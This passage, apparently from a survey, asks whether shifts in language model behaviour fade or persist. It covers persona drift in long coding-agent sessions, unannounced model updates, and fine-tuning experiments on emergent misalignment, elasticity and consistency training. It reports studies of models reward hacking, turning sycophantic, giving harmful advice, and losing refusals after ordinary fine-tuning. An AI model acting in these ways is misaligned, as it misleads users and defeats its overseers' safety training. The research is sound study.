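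Replacing the history with a neutral summary led to recovery in 11 of the 14 cases, so compaction removes many such disturbances but not all. Summaries can also introduce problems. In a web research task, Wan and colleagues compared agents that periodically lost all their recent history, some with a summary of it and some without. Agents with a summary answered before reaching the step limit in 64 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent for agents without one. But only 37 percent of the early answers from agents with a summary were correct, compared with 56 percent from those without. Overall accuracy was similar, at 28 percent with a summary and 25 percent without.

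The table compares the main designs by what ended, what remained in context and how long observation lasted.

| Disturbance | Did it end? | Did its text stay in context? | Observed afterwards | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona missing from Paul's system prompt | Only when the persona returned | The history did | A few turns | Ended when the persona returned |
| Bad example in the maze, six-round window | Yes | No, but later imitations did | Up to 60 steps | Still reduced performance |
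| Wrong values that the user corrected | Yes | Yes | The final answer | Often survived the correction |
| Temporary profit goal | Yes | Yes | 10 steps | Depended on the model and the length of the phase |
| One-reply persona reminder | Yes | No, but the improved reply did | 4 to 8 turns | Mostly faded |

The maze experiment shows that removing the original text is not enough if later replies have already copied the disturbance. Removing text also doesn't repair a portfolio or any other record outside the conversation. Persistence may also depend on what the disturbance changes. The student persona faded and agents without Paul's persona called themselves Claude, in both cases moving toward the model's usual behaviour. After a false claim or a bad route, the model has no such default to return to and may rely mainly on the history to determine what comes next. This would explain why persona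 reminders wear off while mistakes persist, but no experiment has compared the two kinds of disturbance in the same sessions.

Most of the observation periods are also too short to show permanence. With 10 or 20 runs per condition, ten steps are hardly enough to distinguish a ρ of 0.99 from a unit root. None of these studies added a second, unrelated disturbance after the first had taken hold, so even the effects that lasted to the end could be level shifts.

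## Observation of AI systems in real use

In the experiments so far, researchers planted the disturbances, and most sessions ended within a few dozen steps. Programmers' sessions with coding agents can run for thousands of steps. *ContextEcho* collected 57 such sessions (32 from Anthropic's Claude Code and 25 from OpenAI's Codex CLI) from 29 donors. Its lead session has 1,242 turns, made up of 9,643 messages, or agent steps. Nobody disturbed these sessions on purpose. The researchers asked whether hours of coding change how a model talks about itself, and whether any change keeps growing.

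### Questions put to a copy

The researchers cut a copy of a finished transcript at a chosen step, give a model the text up to that point, and ask it one short question, such as which programming language it likes best. They score the answer and discard the copy. In the lead session, they did this at 12 positions: at step 100, shortly before each of the six compactions, and about 100 steps after each of the first five.

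They then ask the same question after filler of the same length and structure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores both answers from 0 to 3. An answer scores 3 if it hedges as a standard assistant would, for instance by denying any personal preferences. It scores 0 if it states a preference as the model's own, with no hedge. The gap is the filler score minus the session score, so a positive gap means the session made the answers more personal.

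The full set has 25 questions, and the main results use the five about coding. In six models with clear drift, the average gap was 0.61 for the coding questions and 0.63 for questions about the model's relationship with the user, but only 0.09 for factual questions about its identity. The models' tone changed, but they still described themselves correctly.

The lead session came from Claude Code running Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the transcript, its gap averaged 0.72 over all 25 questions and 0.63 over the coding questions. Of 23 models from ten organisations, 17 met the researchers' threshold for drift, a gap of at least 0.30 on the coding questions. Most of these models were reading another model's work, so their gaps may partly reflect imitation of Claude's style, and their own sessions might have affected them differently.

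A session can affect a model's behaviour even when the gap is near zero. Claude Opus 4.1 had a gap of −0.05, but when the task called for brief output with no introduction, its replies were typically 7 to 10 times as long after real sessions as after filler.

### Early onset without steady growth

The researchers measured the gap at eight points in the first 1,500 steps of the lead session to find out when it first appears. The table gives six of these measurements. For the three models that changed, most 95 percent intervals extend about 0.4 either side of the measured value.

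| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

A random walk would be unlikely to produce these figures, because its typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps. Sonnet 4.6's gap was 0.68 at step 25 and 0.60 at step 1,500. If a random walk had a typical distance of 0.68 at step 25, its typical distance at step 1,500 would be almost eight times as large, or 5.3, on a scale where the gap cannot exceed 3.

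All four models read the same transcript, so the table covers only one case. The full set of 57 sessions is better evidence. The researchers measured Claude Sonnet 5 at ten evenly spaced points in each session, as well as around the compactions. The gap was present at the first point and was on average 0.041 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first third. No single session had a detectable trend.

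The method may explain part of this flatness, because the model received only a fixed length of preceding text at each point. An earlier event could therefore affect its answer only if later messages still reflected it. When the test was repeated with complete histories, the gap changed by an average of 0.01 from start to end, with a 95 percent interval of −0.17 to 0.18. That interval is wide enough that the average gap of 0.165 could have doubled or disappeared over a session.

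The size of the gap also depends on which model judges it. Across five judging models, Sonnet 5's average gap ranged from −0.116 to 0.166. Combining the scores of a Claude and a GPT judge gave a gap of 0.025, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect is clearer in Qwen3-32B, an open model, whose gap averaged 0.469 with a different judge and was positive in all 57 sessions.

Compaction did not reliably reset the tone. Over 169 compactions, the gap fell by an average of 0.03, with an interval from a fall of 0.074 to a rise of 0.019. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 as not meaningful. That margin is generous for a gap of 0.165, because a fall of 0.074 would remove 45 percent of the gap. In the lead session, the later measurement also came about 100 steps after each compaction, whereas Sonnet 4.6 had needed at most 25 steps to develop its full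 gap, so a compaction could have reset the tone completely without the reset showing up in the measurement.

### A shift, or a condition that never ended

An early step followed by a flat stretch could be a level shift or the effect of continued pressure on a trend-stationary series. The shock had not ended here, because the sessions were still producing coding text right up to each measurement. With ρ = 0.9 per step, a trend-stationary series would cover 93 percent of the distance to its new level in 25 steps and look flat from then on.

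The control experiments support this second reading. When the researchers replaced a session's text with a shuffled version, or with text from an unrelated real session, the average gap changed by less than 0.02. The tone therefore seems to depend on the kind of text in the model's context, not on what happened earlier in that particular session. For example, if a user insulted the agent at turn 10, text from an unrelated session without that insult would still shift the tone about as much on average.

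Sonnet 5's gap was 0.684 when measured against an empty context instead of filler, so meaningless filler text alone seems to account for about three-quarters of the difference between a fresh chat and a long coding session.

To test the coding as a one-off shock, researchers would have to stop it, continue with ordinary conversation, and then compare the model with a copy that had the same conversation without the coding. The filler control does not provide that comparison because it leaves the coding out entirely instead of stopping it partway through. The recordings also do not include an undisturbed copy of any session.

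The choice of sessions may also make behaviour look steadier than it is. The donors came disproportionately from one professional network, and people may abandon a session when the agent starts to behave badly, leaving it too short to include in a study of long sessions.

### One inserted exchange

The researchers made one deliberate change to the copies, inserting a short exchange of about 78 tokens before asking a question. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, and gave a bare one-line command as an example reply. This anchor raised the scores of nearly all the models to close to 3. It worked better in the conversation than in the system prompt, where a reminder with the same identity content brought Sonnet 4.5's score to 2.57 instead of 3.00.

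The effect did not measurably fade. Sonnet 4.5 still scored 3 on all five coding questions after 20 further exchanges. Sonnet 5 stayed near the top of the scale about 100 messages after the insertion. If the effect had decayed with ρ = 0.99 per message, only 37 percent of the improvement would have remained by then, and the scores would have dropped visibly.

However, this is weak evidence for a unit root. Scores at the top of a scale can hide a decline, since an effect stronger than a score of 3 requires could weaken considerably before any answer fell below 3. More importantly, the reminder stayed in the context window, and it told the model that it had no preferences. A model that denies having a favourite language 100 messages later may be following an instruction that still applies. By contrast, the effects of the persona reminders that Leins and colleagues tested mostly faded once the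 software had deleted the reminders.

Placebo exchanges had the same structure as the anchor but dealt with a different subject, such as converting units. Sonnet 5 scored 1.54 without any insertion, between 1.90 and 2.16 with the placebos, and 2.91 with the anchor. Interrupting the session with any orderly exchange therefore accounted for between a quarter and almost half of the gain, and the rest came from the reminder's content.

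The benefit did appear to fade on a different task. The researchers asked Sonnet 5 for output in strict formats, such as a table with an exact header. The anchor had neither mentioned nor demonstrated these formats. Copies without an insertion passed 82.1 percent of the time at both measurements.

| Inserted exchange | Passed straight after | Passed about 100 messages later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.1% | 82.1% |
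| Anchor | 95.0% | 85.4% |
| Unit-conversion placebo | 97.1% | 81.7% |

Because the copies differ only in the insertion, these figures come closer to an impulse response than anything else in *ContextEcho*. They cover only 20 sessions and two distances, too few to tell whether the anchor's last 3.3 points were real or to estimate the shape of the decline. Still, the same exchange seems to have had a lasting effect on one behaviour and a temporary effect on another, a difference that a single persistence coefficient for the whole model would miss.

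### From one release to the next

Developers regularly replace deployed models, and the gap can change abruptly when they do. The gap was −0.05 for Opus 4.1 and 0.04 for Opus 4.8, but 1.20 for Opus 5. For Sonnet, it fell from 0.72 in Sonnet 4.6 to 0.16 in Sonnet 5. The older models' figures come from the lead session and the newer models' from a larger sample, which explains some of the change. Haiku 4.5, which was tested on both, had a gap of 0.83 on the lead session and 0.62 on the larger sample.

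A new model release is only loosely comparable to a round of fine-tuning. If a developer trains the new model from scratch, a trait cannot pass to it through the old weights. The trait would have to come through reused data, reused rewards, or examples that an earlier model generated.

Early work on model releases compared only two versions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) recounts that they also put the same questions to one version twice, and its answers differed at rates of 2.8 and 7.0 percent. Such a repeat indicates how much of the apparent change is noise. Kaplan objects that none of the studies of deployed models reviewed in that paper states how small a change it could have detected. Comparing two versions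 also measures only one change, so it cannot show whether that change later faded.

At least three versions of a model are needed to tell whether a change fades or lasts. Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of the open models Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma in *The Moving Target*, using five sets of questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. Nearly half of the changes were for the worse.

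Their published scores allow a rough test of persistence. If scores followed a random walk without drift, the second change in score would reverse the direction of the first in half of all cases. If scores varied independently around a fixed level, this would happen in two-thirds of cases. Four model lines and five sets of questions give 20 cases, so the expected number of reversals is 10 for a random walk and about 13 for independent variation. The actual number is 11, which is compatible with both. The generations also differ in size and training data, so even a clear result would not have shown whether a single disturbance fades or lasts.

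*The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports that the average sycophancy score of Google's Gemini models rose from 1.43 for Gemini 2.0 to 1.83 for Gemini 2.5, then fell to 1.48 for Gemini 3.0. About an eighth of the rise remained in Gemini 3.0, and its score did not differ significantly from Gemini 2.0's. A restoring force, such as training aimed at reducing sycophancy, could explain the fall. But a random walk can also step up and then down, and nobody can observe how sycophantic Gemini 3.0 would have been if Gemini 2.5 had been less sycophantic.

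### Updates that nobody announced

Outsiders may not know how many versions of a model they have tested. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) used simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas to test how ChatGPT models responded over 20 turns. They reached the models through an API, the connection programmers use, and compared their October 2025 results with the SpiralBench project's results from August.

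In August, the model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the model behind the same name showed about the reverse. The results for GPT-4o hardly changed, so a difference in procedure is an unlikely explanation. The comparison used only 14 opening prompts, but a reversal that large would be hard to attribute to chance. A researcher who treated the two measurements as points in one model's history would mistake an ordinary model replacement for a very large shock.

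Such changes seem to be fairly common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 model endpoints from ten providers over more than four months. For each check, the researchers requested a single token and tracked the probabilities the model gave it, which reveals small changes cheaply. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where users might expect stability. Two of the providers replied that they could not share details.

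Probabilities like these can show when a change happened, but not what caused it or how it affected behaviour. An unannounced update can look like a disturbance that never faded, and a second update that undoes the first can look like a disturbance fading on its own.

### Goblins in successive GPT models

A developer knows when it changed a model and can search the training data for causes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one habit through several releases. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 and rose further with GPT-5.4. An optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

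The cause was a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy style during reinforcement learning. In 76.2 percent of the data sets OpenAI audited, the reward favoured outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over outputs that didn't. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the words also became more common without the prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Some outputs could then serve as fine-tuning examples, which would strengthen the habit and pass it on.

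Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell when OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Like the return of Paul's persona, this was a change in the prompt, so it reveals little about the weights. GPT-5.5 is more interesting because it never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

The source of the habit had probably not been withdrawn, so this case is closer to continued pressure than to a shock, although on a chart it would look like a disturbance that outlasted its cause and grew. GPT-5.5 had started training before the developers found the faulty reward, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with the two words. Such data could pass a trait to a new model even if the new model does not inherit the old one's weights.

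The decisive evidence would come from the first model trained entirely after the reward was removed, but OpenAI gives no figures for one. Any such figures will also be hard to interpret, because the developers removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data at the same time. If later models stop mentioning goblins, the filter may have eliminated a habit that would otherwise have lasted. Removing the reward while keeping the old examples would test whether the habit fades on its own. Returning to an earlier release would not test this, because it only restores weights saved before the change.

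## Experiments that train a behaviour in and then out

OpenAI made two changes at once when it dealt with the goblins, but in an experiment researchers can make one change at a time. They score a model, fine-tune it toward some behaviour, fine-tune it again on different data, and score it again. How to interpret the final score depends on the data used in the second fine-tuning.

A second round of training that opposes the behaviour, such as polite replies after rude ones, can return the score to its starting value even if the behaviour follows a random walk, so the return is not evidence of a restoring force. A return counts as spontaneous fading only if the second round is unrelated to the behaviour. Even then, researchers need a control run from the same starting model that receives only the second round, because ordinary fine-tuning can change behaviour too. In *Persona Features Control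 Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, GPT-4o became mildly misaligned and slightly incoherent after only 5 to 10 steps on harmless human data.

### How little it takes to reverse emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. Betley and colleagues first described it in 2025, after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

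*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* studied a copy of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The researchers trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. In each case, 140 examples (35 steps of four) almost eliminated the misalignment, leaving 0.1 percent of answers misaligned with secure code (a single ambiguous case) and 0.5 percent with health advice.

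Training on secure code directly opposes the original training. Health advice is closer to unrelated data, but each example still shows an assistant helping a user correctly, which a misaligned model often fails to do. Neither test therefore shows the misalignment fading on its own.

The model trained on secure code also wrote less insecure code than the one trained on health advice. The researchers suggest that data from the same domain reverses the original training more fully, while data from another domain mainly suppresses its side effects. The projection account predicts this if the health examples share some directions in the weights with general good conduct but few with secure coding. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour declined, but some kinds had not returned to their original level after 180 steps.

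Whether a behaviour appears to be gone can also depend on the test questions. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that models fine-tuned on misaligned data and then on harmless data could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the misaligned data. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) found that, in small models trained on an artificial grammar, fine-tuning suppressed a behaviour quickly but degraded the internal representations behind it only after much longer training.

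Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, added a third round. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply after 40 safe examples, and the second risky round failed to bring it back, which looked like a level shift. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second risky round misaligned the model again. They also attribute most of the apparent speed of the realignment to the difference in length. Other reports of quick reversal could have the same flaw if their good and bad examples differ in more than content.

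*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) trained one copy of each of 12 open models on insecure code and another on secure code, then measured the difference in alignment between the copies to remove the effect of fine-tuning on code in general. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly misaligned with both random seeds tested. Quick reversal in GPT-4o is therefore weak evidence about models in general, since many show no effect to reverse.

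Where misalignment appeared, it came late. At the last checkpoint without a significant difference between the copies, models had already learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 reached this point after 8 of about 40 steps. The size of the shock depends heavily on how long the round lasts, and stopping early can prevent most of it. However, an effect can be present without being significant, and under adversarial prompts the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version. Misalignment that appears only in the last part of a round might also take little training to remove, but Schreiber and Goldstein did not test this.

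Better-aligned models also fell further, with a correlation of −0.60 between initial alignment and the change. That correlation could arise even if initial alignment had no influence on the outcome. If all models ended at about the same level, those that started higher would have fallen further.

### Elasticity and the pull of pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a restoring force, called elasticity, that pulls a model toward the behaviour it learned in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict general text. Alignment is a much shorter later stage that teaches the model to be helpful and safe. If elasticity exists, safety training is itself a shock whose effect fades.

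The argument treats a language model as a program for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so better predictions mean shorter files. Suppose a model compresses a large pretraining set D₁ and a small alignment set D₂ together, and someone adds a still smaller set D₃. Ji and colleagues prove that compression worsens on both older sets, but at very different rates:

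dγ₂/dl = Θ(k · dγ₁/dl), where k = |D₁|/|D₂|

Here γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model compresses each set, l is the size of D₃ relative to D₂, and Θ means equal up to a constant factor. If the pretraining set is a thousand times as large as the alignment set, compression of the alignment set worsens roughly a thousand times as fast. Ji and colleagues compare this to a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same force stretches the soft one much more.

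The theorem supports a restoring force less strongly than the analogy suggests. It assumes that the model fits all three sets at once, whereas ordinary fine-tuning without replay uses only the new data. The theorem also implies that the model gets worse on the pretraining set, so the model loses alignment faster than it loses pretraining, which is different from moving back toward pretraining.

Ji and colleagues therefore also ran experiments to test for "resistance", the tendency of a pretrained model to keep its original behaviour, by checking whether training backward is easier than training forward. They divided a fine-tuning set into three equal parts and saved a version of the model after training on each. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones (forward) and later versions on the answers of earlier ones (backward). The loss was lower in the backward direction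 in all 27 comparisons, which covered three base models and three data sets. Averaged over the published figures, the backward loss was 16 percent lower for general instructions, 11 percent lower for questions about truthfulness and 5 percent lower for safety conversations.

But the two directions have different target texts, and training loss depends on how unpredictable the target text is as well as how far the model is from producing it. If earlier versions wrote more predictable answers, the backward loss would be lower even without any pull toward pretraining. Subtracting each set's loss under the version that wrote it would remove this difference.

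"Rebound" is an aligned model's quick return towards its pretrained behaviour when it is trained in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, either favourable film reviews or safe replies, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models with more positive training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster once the negative training began and ended up lower than those of models with less. The fall then slowed, which Ji and colleagues attribute to the models already being close to their pretrained behaviour. Rebound was stronger in larger Qwen models (up to 7 billion parameters) and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining (from 2 to 3 trillion tokens).

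The negative examples oppose the positive ones, so the fall in the behaviour is not spontaneous fading either. The faster initial fall needs no special explanation, because any restoring force is stronger when the deviation is larger.

First-order recovery does not explain the most distinctive result of the rebound experiment, which is that the models with more positive training ended up lower. If every model keeps the same share of its distance from the target at each step, the one that starts higher stays higher, and the gap only narrows. The order could reverse only if extra positive training made the model easier to move or the model overshot, and a simple restoring force predicts neither.

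### Harmless data after alignment

A better test of elasticity is to train an aligned model on harmless data and see whether it returns to its pretrained behaviour. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using 3,000 examples from Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions and answers. When the examples were chosen at random, some of the effect of safety training faded, even though none of the examples were unsafe. Attempts to obtain harmful replies succeeded 12.7 percent of the time in Qwen2.5-7B, up from 2.1 percent, and 9.8 percent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B, up from 3.2 percent.

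Measured by KL divergence, Qwen ended closer to its pretrained version (0.15) than to its aligned one (0.23), as elasticity would predict. But Llama stayed much closer to its aligned version (0.11) than to its pretrained one (0.55).

The choice of examples also mattered. Those that produced the largest gradients raised the attack success rate to 18.4 percent in Qwen and 15.1 percent in Llama, while examples with moderate gradients raised it only to 5.8 and 4.9 percent. Bach and colleagues describe the large-gradient examples as mostly short-answer tasks, where the aligned model's long replies differ sharply from the brief answers it is being trained to give. They interpret the result as elasticity, a pull back towards pretraining, but the new examples may have pushed the models away from their aligned style without any such pull.

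In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found no return to earlier behaviour. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only how much the text discussed AI and how favourably. All models then had the same post-training, first on instruction examples and then on preferred and rejected answers. To test for elasticity, they trained the finished models on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training.

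| | Ji and colleagues, rebound | Bach and colleagues | Tice and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later data | Opposing examples | Ordinary instructions | Multiple-choice questions and Python |
| Amount | 100 to 2,000 examples | 3,000 examples | 1.86 million conversations |
| What the score measured | Sentiment or safety of replies | Successful attacks | Choice between an aligned and a misaligned action |
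| Return toward pretrained behaviour | Fast, then slower | Partial | None seen |

The type of later training data probably matters more than the amount, which cannot explain the difference because Tice and colleagues used by far the most. Their models had already seen the multiple-choice questions in pretraining and post-training, so part of the later round was closer to replay than to new material. The test was also multiple-choice, and more practice with that format may have kept the answers stable even if the models' free-form replies changed.

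Another possible reason follows from the theorem. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens for post-training, so pretraining was only about 140 times as large. In the rebound experiment, if the 10,000 positive examples averaged 200 tokens each, the ratio would be a million for a model pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. If this ratio determines how easily alignment fades, alignment should fade far more slowly in the models of Tice and colleagues. They also point out that their models are much smaller than the largest ones in use, and that elasticity may grow with scale.

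The main comparison is a forked run over an unusually long period. Before post-training, adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, about 1 percent of all tokens, reduced the share of misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent. After identical post-training, and with a system prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the share was 34 percent without the documents and 9 percent with them. About 70 percent of the original difference therefore remained (25 of 36 points), although part of the change may come from the system prompt. Pretraining can clearly have a lasting effect, even if models don't return to their pretrained behaviour.

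Documents about misbehaving AI raised misaligned choices from 45 to 51 percent, but after post-training, the model trained on them was less misaligned than the one without the extra documents. A positive persistence coefficient cannot produce this reversal, because it can only shrink a difference, not change its sign. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target.

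The timing of the documents also mattered, though not as Pólya's urn would suggest. When documents about well-behaved AI appeared only in the last 1 percent of pretraining, the model made misaligned choices 15.2 percent of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2 percent when they appeared throughout. The late version used less than a tenth as many synthetic tokens. A late disturbance to the weights is not diluted by a large body of earlier replies, as it is in the conversation model that averages all turns equally.

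Better pretraining also did not consistently protect models against emergent misalignment. All the variants became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Tice and colleagues did not test whether models with better pretraining recovered faster afterwards, as they should if that pretraining creates a restoring force.

### Five rounds in alternating directions

The experiments described so far change direction only once or twice. In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) alternated unsafe and safe fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B for five rounds of each. After each round they asked the model unsafe questions and measured the share of unsafe answers. Both kinds of training became less effective, as each unsafe round produced a smaller share of unsafe answers than the last, while the safe rounds left a growing share. General ability declined modestly.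 Zhang and colleagues expect the scores to stabilise eventually, based on trends with two other safe data sets.

The opposite trends are informative, because a constant persistence coefficient could not produce them. Suppose unsafe training pulls the score toward 100 and safe training pulls it toward 0, and each leaves a share ρ of the previous distance. If M_n is the score after the nth unsafe round and R_n the score after the safe round that follows, then

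R_n = ρ·M_n and M_(n+1) = 100(1−ρ) + ρ·R_n

The scores after unsafe rounds and the scores after safe rounds should rise together or fall together, because a higher or lower score after an unsafe round should be followed by a similar shift after the next safe round. With ρ = 0.1 and a starting score of 0, the scores would be 90 after the first unsafe round, 9 after the safe round and 90.9 after the second unsafe round.

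If ρ increases from round to round, however, the scores move as Zhang and colleagues observed. With ρ = 0.1 in the first pair of rounds and 0.3 in the second, the scores are 90 and 9, then 73 and 22. Later rounds therefore change less of what the model already does. Researchers call this declining ability to learn a loss of plasticity. Alternatively, the model may learn to tell the two data sets apart and keep both sets of habits, with the test questions falling somewhere between the two data sets.

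An amount of safe training that restores a model once may not be enough the fifth time. The evidence comes from only one model, and every round repeats the same data, so it does not show what would happen with fresh examples each time.

### A detour that ends at the same setting

A system shows hysteresis when its state depends on its past conditions as well as its current ones. Pollanen (2026), in *The Viscosity of Logic*, looked for hysteresis in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. A setting called β controls the balance between following these preferences and staying close to a reference model.

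Pollanen trained one set of models for 200 steps with β = 0.01. Another set had 200 steps with β = 0.02 before the same 200 steps with β = 0.01. The scores below compare the probabilities a model assigns to correct and incorrect answers, and a positive score means it favours the correct ones.

| Test | Direct path | After the detour | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | +0.29 | −0.12 | 0.032 |
| Output format | −0.76 | −1.02 | 0.021 |
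| Resistance to false claims | −0.75 | −1.71 | 0.109 |

Each figure is an average over five random seeds, and the detour lowered these scores consistently across them. For the logic scores, a rank-based test of the differences gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with five pairs.

Pollanen concludes that exposure to the higher setting caused losses that lowering it again did not repair. But the detour also doubled the amount of training, from 200 to 400 steps. No third group spent all 400 steps at β = 0.01, so the losses could be due to longer training. Two hundred steps may also be too few for recovery. If the effect of the detour faded with ρ = 0.999 per step, 82 percent of it would remain after 200 steps, and slow recovery would look like hysteresis.

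Pollanen treats a higher β as stronger pressure toward the preferred answers, whereas in the standard formulation a higher β keeps the model closer to the reference model. This discrepancy affects the explanation but not the comparison of the two paths. The choice of reference model could matter more, because if the second stage used the model from the first stage as its reference, the training would have helped preserve the detour's effects.

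### Later rounds made from the model's own answers

A later round of training can also include examples of the behaviour it is supposed to remove. Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers to related prompts, usually by training it on its own outputs. It appeals to developers because it needs few or no human labels. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) implanted faults in open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and then applied seven consistency training methods.

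The implanted faults included reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the test without doing the task, and sycophancy, in which it confirms a user's wrong arithmetic. The table shows how often each fault declined across all seven methods. The third column gives the average effect of one method, which trains the model so that its internal state on a biased prompt matches its state on a neutral one. The last column gives the results of a control in which the model trained on one answer per prompt, without choosing between answers or revising them.

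| Implanted fault | Runs in which it declined | Change from matching internal states | Change in the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −7.1 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −0.8 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | −0.7 points |

A fourth fault, reliance on misleading cues in restaurant reviews, declined in half of the runs, as chance would predict.

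Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows because it is a coherent behaviour. Sycophantic answers follow a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, so different samples are consistent with each other, and training for consistency reinforces them. Reward hacking takes many forms, which makes it less stable. As a check, they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts. The answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy.

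The control supports part of this explanation. Plain self-training hardly changed sycophancy, while choosing the model's most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and having the model revise its answers raised it by 7.8. Training a model on its own answers may therefore roughly preserve a fault, but selecting or revising those answers can amplify it, raising ρ above 1. For reward hacking, however, choosing among more answers did not reliably strengthen the effect, and Africa and Mani attribute most of the decline to differences in style between the generated answers and the model's usual output.

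Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in the base versions of Llama 3.1 but stayed about the same in the instruction-tuned versions, apparently because their earlier training gave them some protection. Africa and Mani also saw signs of different behaviour at 70 billion parameters, including an increase in reward hacking, but they ran only one seed per condition at that size.

A model's outputs can also carry a trait that seems unrelated to them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed a trait related to owls through ten generations of models trained on number data. The trait appeared in all of the original model's test answers, in 55.6 percent at generation one and in 21.1 percent at generation ten. The original model had learned the trait from text about owls, so only the first step, to generation one, changed the type of data.

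From generation one to ten, the figures correspond to an average ρ of 0.90 per generation and a half-life of 6.4 generations. If every step had removed the same share as the first, only 0.3 percent would have remained at generation ten. Extrapolating from the first step would therefore greatly underestimate how long the trait lasts. This is one of the few records with enough rounds to estimate a rate, and it fits fading better than a unit root. But the number data probably passed the trait on at each generation, so the rate measures how well the data transmitted it rather than how quickly one model loses it during unrelated training.

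### When later rounds restore, leave or amplify a change

Much of this evidence makes sense if the effect of a later round of training depends on whether its examples involve the changed behaviour and on which answers they teach. Training GPT-4o on secure code taught it the right answers in the situation where it had learned the wrong ones, and this reversed both the coding fault and the broader misalignment. Tice and colleagues trained their models further on multiple-choice questions and Python, which put little pressure on their behaviour in other situations, and the earlier training survived. Consistency training returned to the situation where the fault appeared but used the faulty model's own answers, so the fault could grow.

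This is close to the projection account, in which training corrects only errors that affect predictions on the new data. However, the subject of the data doesn't reliably predict which errors training will correct. Fine-tuning on health advice removed most of the misalignment that insecure code had caused, and fine-tuning on ordinary instructions weakened refusals of harmful requests. Harmless data can also strengthen a fault. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* describes a version of GPT-4o, trained only to be helpful, that sometimes recommended suicide without being asked. Fine-tuning on harmless human data made this more common.

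There is much weaker evidence that models return to their earlier behaviour regardless of the new training data. The rebound experiment used opposing examples, the Dolly examples may have pushed the models in a particular direction, and the longest round of harmless training produced no return. The results do not establish a unit root either, because most of these experiments include only one later round of training, and a difference that remains after one round could be permanent or slowly fading.

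## What stays in the weights after behaviour recovers

A model can return to its old score without returning to its old weights. In the earlier two-weight example, training after the rude round corrected every prediction on the new data but left both weights half a unit off. Whether a shock has faded can therefore depend on whether we measure behaviour or weights. The remaining difference matters if it can affect behaviour later. For instance, the model might learn rudeness faster the next time, or become rude only when a prompt contains a particular word.

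### Rebound and driving forces

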